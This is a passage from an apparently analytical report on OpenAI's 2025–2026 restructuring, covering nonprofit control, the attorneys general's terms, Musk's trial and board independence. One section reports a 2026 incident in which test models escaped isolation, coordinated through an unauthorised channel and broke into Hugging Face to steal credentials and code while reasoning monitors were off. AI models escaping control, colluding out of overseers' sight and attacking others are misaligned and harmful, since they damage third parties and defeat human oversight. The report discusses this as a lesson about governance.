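The lawyers argued that the nonprofit would gain too, because it would hold a substantial stake in the PBC and have access to its technology and staff. They said it could become the best-resourced charity in history. They cited Mozilla as a precedent because a nonprofit foundation controls the company that makes the Firefox browser.

They even quoted the former employees' brief, which called the nonprofit's control critical to attracting and keeping talent. This is in tension with the complaint that OpenAI's structure made recruitment harder. Both could be true if nonprofit control attracted people but capped pay put them off, but that would be a reason to change the pay, not the control.

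The signatories had already answered the argument from competition in April. That argument assumes humanity would be better off if OpenAI reached AGI before its rivals, which they doubted because of OpenAI's record. They cited reports of hurried safety testing and of a broken promise to give 20 percent of its computing power to a safety team. OpenAI differed from its competitors mainly in having a nonprofit with a duty to humanity, and the December plan would have removed that nonprofit from control. This is a strong reply to the claim that OpenAI deserves to win, but a weaker one to the worry that control of a company too poor to compete is worth little. OpenAI's own Charter supports that worry, since it states that OpenAI must stay at the cutting edge.

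People disagreed about how much the structure hindered fundraising. Luigi Zingales, a finance scholar who signed the April letter, argued that capping returns at 100 times the amount invested hardly constrains investment. Lovely noted in Obsolete that Bloomberg had reported an earlier round as oversubscribed, meaning that investors offered more than OpenAI was seeking. Lovely thought this contradicted the lawyers' account, but a round can be oversubscribed even if many investors stay away.

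OpenAI also cited competition with China. In a submission to the White House science office, it had warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States in AI by 2030. The signatories replied that OpenAI was not the only leading American laboratory. If an American victory mattered most, they said, OpenAI could lend its computing power, staff and intellectual property to another American company or to the government. They added that a profit-driven OpenAI might even harm American interests, as they thought the chipmaker Nvidia was doing by lobbying for looser limits on exports to China. Their reply shows that restructuring was not the only way to compete with China, but they did not show that combining efforts would be faster or estimate how long it would take.

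### What the May plan left out

Taylor described the new plan as "extremely close" to the existing structure, and Altman said it worked well enough for investors that they were happy to keep funding OpenAI, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. SoftBank's finance chief said that from its perspective "nothing has really changed". These reactions are awkward for OpenAI because they imply either that investors had never needed the nonprofit to give up control or that the control it was keeping no longer troubled them.

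Not For Private Gain (2025), the group behind the April letter, wrote to the attorneys general again on 12 May. It said the revised plan might be "a step in the right direction" but changed only three entries in its table of safeguards. The first two safeguards went from "no" to "no by default", and the group now listed the profit cap as definitely gone. OpenAI had published few details, so the group assumed that the ordinary rules of Delaware law would apply. It was therefore criticizing OpenAI for not promising certain protections, some of which OpenAI might still add.

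The group's main concern was that a PBC's directors would have a legal duty to balance the mission against profit, whoever appointed them, while the existing operating agreement put the mission first. If the directors approved a profitable release that the nonprofit considered reckless, the nonprofit could dismiss them, but their replacements would have the same duty and might feel bound to make the same choice. The group may have overstated the difficulty, because a nonprofit can pick directors who care a great deal about safety and PBC law leaves them some discretion. Still, those directors could lawfully choose profit over the mission, which the operating agreement did not allow.

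The group also objected that choosing directors gives the nonprofit much less control than running the company. As the for-profit's sole manager, the nonprofit could fire its executives directly, a power that *Group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring raises concerns about new revamp plan* (Tong, 2025) singled out. Under the new plan, it would have to work through the PBC's board. That board would probably have the same members as the nonprofit's at first, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI Reverses Course, Says Its Nonprofit Will Continue to Control Business*, so the difference would be small in practice until the memberships diverged. The attorneys general could act only through the nonprofit, so they would lose influence too. Large shareholders could in theory enforce the PBC's public benefit purpose, but the group found no reported case of anyone doing so in the decade or more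 since Delaware passed its PBC law.

Three days later, OpenAI clarified in a letter to Bonta that the nonprofit would have sole power to appoint the PBC's directors. It could also remove them at any time for any reason, and veto a change of mission or a sale. Whitmer told Obsolete that he was glad of this, but called it "a far cry from the direct control" the nonprofit still had.

The group proposed a remedy that would have let OpenAI become a public benefit corporation (PBC). Under it, OpenAI would write into the PBC's founding certificate that directors owe their first duty to the mission and Charter. It would also either preserve the nonprofit's existing powers by contract or create another enforcer as independent as the attorneys general. In the final terms that October, OpenAI accepted a duty to put the mission first in safety and security decisions, according to Not For Private Gain's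 *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

Kokotajlo did not sign the 12 May letter. Its five signatories were Hedley, Whitmer, Nathan Calvin of Encode, Vivian Dong of Whitmer's organisation and Michael Dorff, a law professor at UCLA. The May plan clearly did not meet some of the demands Kokotajlo had endorsed in April, including keeping the profit cap, so he probably still had objections. But the detailed criticisms and proposed compromise in the May letter came from its signatories.

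### The August letter

On 4 August more than 100 people and organisations published an open letter asking OpenAI to explain its plans. Encode (2025) announced that the April letter's lead authors had organised it with the watchdog group the Midas Project and with EyesOnOpenAI, the new name of the California coalition. The signatories complained that OpenAI was "sitting on both sides of the table in a closed boardroom" (quoted in Al-Sibai, *Top AI Experts Concerned That OpenAI Has Betrayed Humankind*).

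Kokotajlo very probably signed this letter. Encode counted nine former OpenAI team members among the signatories but did not name them all. *OpenAI sparks trust crisis*, a post on an internet forum, lists nine, including him. The post is a poor source for details, since it garbles his job title and mentions eight questions where Encode counted seven. But its number of former team members matches Encode's, which makes its list more credible.

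According to the post, the signatories also accused OpenAI of quietly letting the profit cap grow by 20 percent a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would pass 600 times within a decade, so even under the existing cap, the nonprofit would become steadily less likely to receive money.

The signatories asked about the legal priority of the mission, the nonprofit's future role, directors' financial conflicts, the profit cap, the commercial use of AGI and the Charter. OpenAI had answered some of these questions in its letter to Bonta, but the public had learned of that letter only because Obsolete obtained it. The signatories also asked about the operating agreement between the nonprofit and the for-profit company. OpenAI had quoted parts of the agreement but never published all of it, so outsiders could not tell exactly which powers the nonprofit would give up.

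## The restructuring, the trial and the first year of the new structure, October 2025 to December 2026

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025, after the two attorneys general agreed not to object. The for-profit company became OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. The agreements answered some of the questions in the August letter by specifying in writing which powers the nonprofit would keep.

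### The terms of October 2025

Bonta's conditions are in a memorandum of understanding dated 27 October (California Department of Justice, 2025). Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection the next day (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions.

The most important one is that the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on "safety and security issues". This rule is in the company's certificate of incorporation, its founding document under Delaware law. On other matters, such as lobbying, directors can weigh the mission against profit, as they could at any PBC.

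The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee's chair may not be a director of the PBC. Only the nonprofit can appoint the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them. Shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

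OpenAI also had to adopt the Charter as the principles by which the PBC pursues its mission, and to publish a progress report at least once a year. It had to make senior executives available to meet the attorneys general's offices every quarter. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said the concessions would ensure that "safety will be prioritized".

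The nonprofit received 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant for more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI did not say how many more. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that the warrant would give the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed, even though it also has to decide whether a release should wait.

The table draws on the group's comparison of the three structures and separates the different things that "nonprofit control" can mean.

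| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit runs the business | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit chooses the directors | Yes, as manager | No | Yes, but shareholders can remove some |
| Nonprofit can veto safety decisions | Yes, as manager | No | Yes |
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
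| Stop-and-assist clause applies | Yes | No by default | Yes, through the Charter |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Reportedly 9–19% | 26%, plus the warrant |

The nonprofit's right to govern AGI was the largest loss. OpenAI's new contract with Microsoft also no longer excludes AGI. Altman testified in May 2026 that Microsoft can commercialise only what OpenAI commercialises, so OpenAI could still hold something back for safety reasons (KTVU, *Live updates*). But the nonprofit can no longer decide on other grounds, such as fairness, who should own AGI or how to share it.

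Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, wrote that OpenAI still had "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". He was comparing OpenAI with its rivals, whereas Kokotajlo and his co-signers had judged it by its own promises. According to OpenAI's write-up of a company event that week, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon said the restructuring removed the biggest bottleneck to progress in AI, which was access to computing power.

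### Overlapping boards and an unenforceable promise

When the restructuring took effect, every director of the nonprofit also sat on the PBC's board except Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. This overlap makes the nonprofit's power to dismiss the PBC's directors less useful as a check, because nearly all the people who would have to use it would be dismissing themselves or their colleagues.

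The overlap between the boards could even make OpenAI's leaders harder to challenge. Not For Private Gain noted that if most of the nonprofit's directors were loyal mainly to the company, their appointment power would chiefly protect them against large shareholders such as Microsoft. It cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had considered such powers in February 2025, possibly to fend off Musk's takeover bid. The attorneys general tried to limit the problem by requiring yearly training for directors who serve on both boards. They also required that, within a year, at least one director besides Kolter serve only on the nonprofit's board.

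The Charter's stop-and-assist clause has a different weakness. It is not in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, where, according to Not For Private Gain, it would have to be to bind the company legally. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got", and the attorneys general could object if OpenAI abandoned it altogether. But they would find it much harder to show that OpenAI had broken the clause, because OpenAI judges whether the clause's conditions are met.

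It is also unclear whether stopping would count as a safety decision. In the earlier example, OpenAI's shareholders would lose $150 billion if the company stopped to help a rival that was ahead. The directors must ignore that loss if stopping is a safety decision, but must weigh it if stopping is a business decision. OpenAI has not said publicly how it distinguishes the two, so the mission-only rule may or may not cover the situation that worried the former employees most.

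### Reactions to the settlement

Not For Private Gain's November statement called the result "a substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan but "still inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission". The group could not say whether the nonprofit had received fair value, because OpenAI had not disclosed the details of the old profit cap or the new warrant. The group thought an even exchange was unlikely.

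Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, was harsher. In Public Citizen's *New OpenAI Restructuring Subordinating Nonprofit to For-profit is 'Impermissible'*, he said the nonprofit had been "at the beck and call" of the business since the board crisis of 2023 and would not use its powers. He wanted the attorneys general to dissolve the nonprofit and give its resources, including the value of its controlling interest, to new charities. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes him as calling the nonprofit's control "illusory".

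Weissman's remedy would have exchanged the nonprofit's control for money, and the April letter had argued that no price could justify that. The remedy makes sense only if the nonprofit would never use its veto. Kolter's evidence at trial the following May suggests that this assumption was too pessimistic.

Four people signed the November statement: Hedley, Whitmer, Vivian Dong and Nathan Calvin. Kokotajlo did not, but this is weak evidence of his views, because the statement came from the campaign's organisers and they did not open it to the April signatories. They thanked those signatories without attributing a view to them. Kokotajlo's opinion of the October terms is not known. Of the six safeguards he had asked the attorneys general to preserve, two survived on paper: the majority-independent board and the stop-and-assist clause. The priority of the mission and the duty that attorneys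 general can enforce survived in part. The profit cap and the nonprofit's right to govern AGI did not survive.

### Campbell's evidence and Musk's defeat

Musk's remaining claims went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. On 7 May his lawyers called Rosie Campbell, one of the twelve people named in the former employees' brief. Gonzalez Rogers had refused the brief partly because it contained factual assertions. Campbell could testify to some of those assertions, and OpenAI's lawyers could question her about them.

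According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Campbell said OpenAI's mission had attracted her to the company, but that the company focused less on research and more on commercial products during her years there. After Altman's reinstatement in 2023, she worried that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. She worked on the AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and was especially concerned that a few companies might control too much of the technology. At the end of 2024 she learned that OpenAI would dissolve the team. OpenAI let its members look for other jobs there, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, so she left. She thought OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission without that work.

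In cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyers asked her whether she understood that developing AI takes massive computing power of the kind Microsoft supplied. She agreed that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". The April letter had made the same distinction between building AGI and making sure it benefits humanity, and the distinction bears directly on OpenAI's main argument for restructuring. Her evidence about the teams is less conclusive, since a company can reorganise safety work without giving it up. Kolter, testifying for the defence, said that about 200 people at OpenAI worked on safety and that he had not seen the company put profit first.

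The expert witnesses disagreed about whether the charity had lost out. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, said the nonprofit had given up significant value in 2023 and 2025 without properly assessing what it got in return. An OpenAI lawyer asked him what part of its mission the nonprofit could not afford, given a stake then worth about $200 billion. Schizer replied that it could have had more. John Coates, a Harvard law professor testifying for OpenAI, said that growth from $60 million to $200 billion was very rare. In these answers, neither witness addressed the April letter's claim that control was worth more to the mission than any sum.

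On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, after time limits of two to three years, depending on the claim. Musk had testified that Microsoft's earlier investments did not breach the trust and that the "looting" came with its $10 billion deal in 2023, which would put his August 2024 federal complaint within the limits. OpenAI's lawyers argued that any trust had ended in September 2020, when his contributions stopped, and that he sued only after OpenAI had become a strong competitor to xAI.

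The jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims. The verdict form, which The Decoder (2026) reproduces, shows that the jurors answered only the questions about time limits. They did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI had breached one. The verdict also did not settle whether the October 2025 restructuring served the nonprofit's mission, which was the former employees' concern. The attorneys general kept their powers over the charity.

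Musk called the result "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California (Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). It is unclear how far the appeal has progressed. He had asked for hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status.

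### The safety committee's first test

In November 2025, Not For Private Gain named five signs that would show OpenAI was taking its new structure seriously. Directors would manage their divided loyalties openly, the nonprofit would gain an independent chief executive and a new independent director with relevant expertise, the safety committee would have proper resources, and OpenAI would tell the public more. The safety committee matters most because its veto is the strongest power the nonprofit kept.

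Kolter testified in May that the committee had twice formally asked for a model's release to be delayed. He said its requests for more information had delayed other releases, and he reported no resistance from the company. His testimony is the best public evidence that the veto works. But he joined the board in August 2024, before the new rules took effect, and without dates for the two requests, we cannot tell whether the committee made them under those rules. He also did not say what risks had prompted them.

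A much harder test came on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed the evidence in September. About 1,200 copies of the models, meant to work as separate agents, had exchanged messages through a channel they were not supposed to have, and some 700 took part in the attack. They stole Hugging Face's internal credentials and copied private code. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible.

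OpenAI's staff had already linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed the tests three days later. Monitors that read the models' written reasoning were not running on these tests.

The committee's power to halt releases does little about a model that causes harm before its release. Its remit also covers model development, so it could have demanded changes to the tests, but only if someone told it about the warning signs. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone did. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing its investigation. As of September, there was no public evidence that the committee's part-time directors had their own staff.

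In response, OpenAI said in August that it had paused a significant number of training and testing jobs for its forthcoming model Astra until they met stricter security requirements. It also promised to update its Preparedness Framework, the policy for deciding when a model is safe to release. It had not revised the framework since April 2025, despite committing to a yearly review, and that version did not mention the committee's power to stop a release. OpenAI also asked California's governor to strengthen the state's AI safety law with shutdown controls and independent audits. In 2024 Kokotajlo had criticised the company for opposing an earlier California bill.

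### Directors, staff and public reporting

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the nonprofit's board but not the for-profit's. This met the attorneys general's deadline with about six weeks to spare. The website *OpenAI Report Card* gave OpenAI credit for the minimum "but not the intent", because nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still served on both boards, and suggested the appointment was a public relations move. The website probably comes from EyesOnOpenAI, the California coalition, because one of the site's supporting documents shares a file host with the coalition's letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, though this doesn't prove authorship.

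The criticism of Christiano's appointment seems too harsh. Not For Private Gain had asked for an independent director with expertise in the nonprofit's new duties, and he fits that description, whatever OpenAI's motives for appointing him. The complaint about the rest of the board is stronger. Two directors who joined both boards in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are OpenAI customers. Before Christiano joined, six of the nonprofit's ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, by Not For Private Gain's count. The PBC's board decides which of its own members are independent.

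*OpenAI Report Card* also faults OpenAI for removing safety from its mission statement, a change that Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, dates to the restructuring. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the purpose in the Articles of Incorporation that the April letter quoted also lacked the word "safely", and the new certificate has a specific rule about safety decisions. The website's point that OpenAI dissolved four safety-focused teams in about two years is more substantial and fits Campbell's testimony.

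The nonprofit still had no chief executive in early September. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". That description leaves out the oversight role the attorneys general had negotiated. OpenAI had also published little about how directors handle their two sets of duties. Its first annual progress report, due around late October 2026, had not appeared by early September.

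Public authorities have been more active. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Bracy (2026) and Orson Aguilar wrote that Bonta's office had confirmed an ongoing investigation of OpenAI. By September the office was also investigating the Hugging Face incident. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October.

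### The Foundation's wealth and the planned share offering

The New York Times reported on 1 December 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation had become the largest American charity by assets. According to the excerpt in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the foundation's tax filing valued its stake at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, with $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares. The foundation had begun 2025 with about $14 million on hand.

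The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025. *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reports that it then approved $1 billion in grants over eight months of 2026. This sum is only about 0.6 percent of the Foundation's assets. OpenAI has promised $25 billion for health research and for protecting society against AI's risks, but has not said when it will spend the money.

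OpenAI has filed initial paperwork to sell shares to the public, and its finance chief told staff in August that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner. The nonprofit appoints the PBC's directors through Class N stock, a special class separate from its 26 percent stake. Bracy and Aguilar pointed out that the nonprofit could therefore sell its whole stake and still choose the board. They asked the SEC to pause the offering or attach conditions until OpenAI had disclosed the risks of this arrangement to investors.

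Selling shares would still weaken the nonprofit's position. Shareholders need two-thirds of the votes to remove a director. If the nonprofit votes its 26 percent against a removal, about 90 percent of the remaining shares must be voted in favor for it to pass. If the nonprofit's stake fell to 10 percent, about 74 percent of the remaining shares would be enough. Most of the nonprofit's wealth is in these shares, and the more it sells to pay for grants, the easier it becomes for investors to remove directors who put the mission first. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit's appointment powers and the safety committee's rights will survive the offering.
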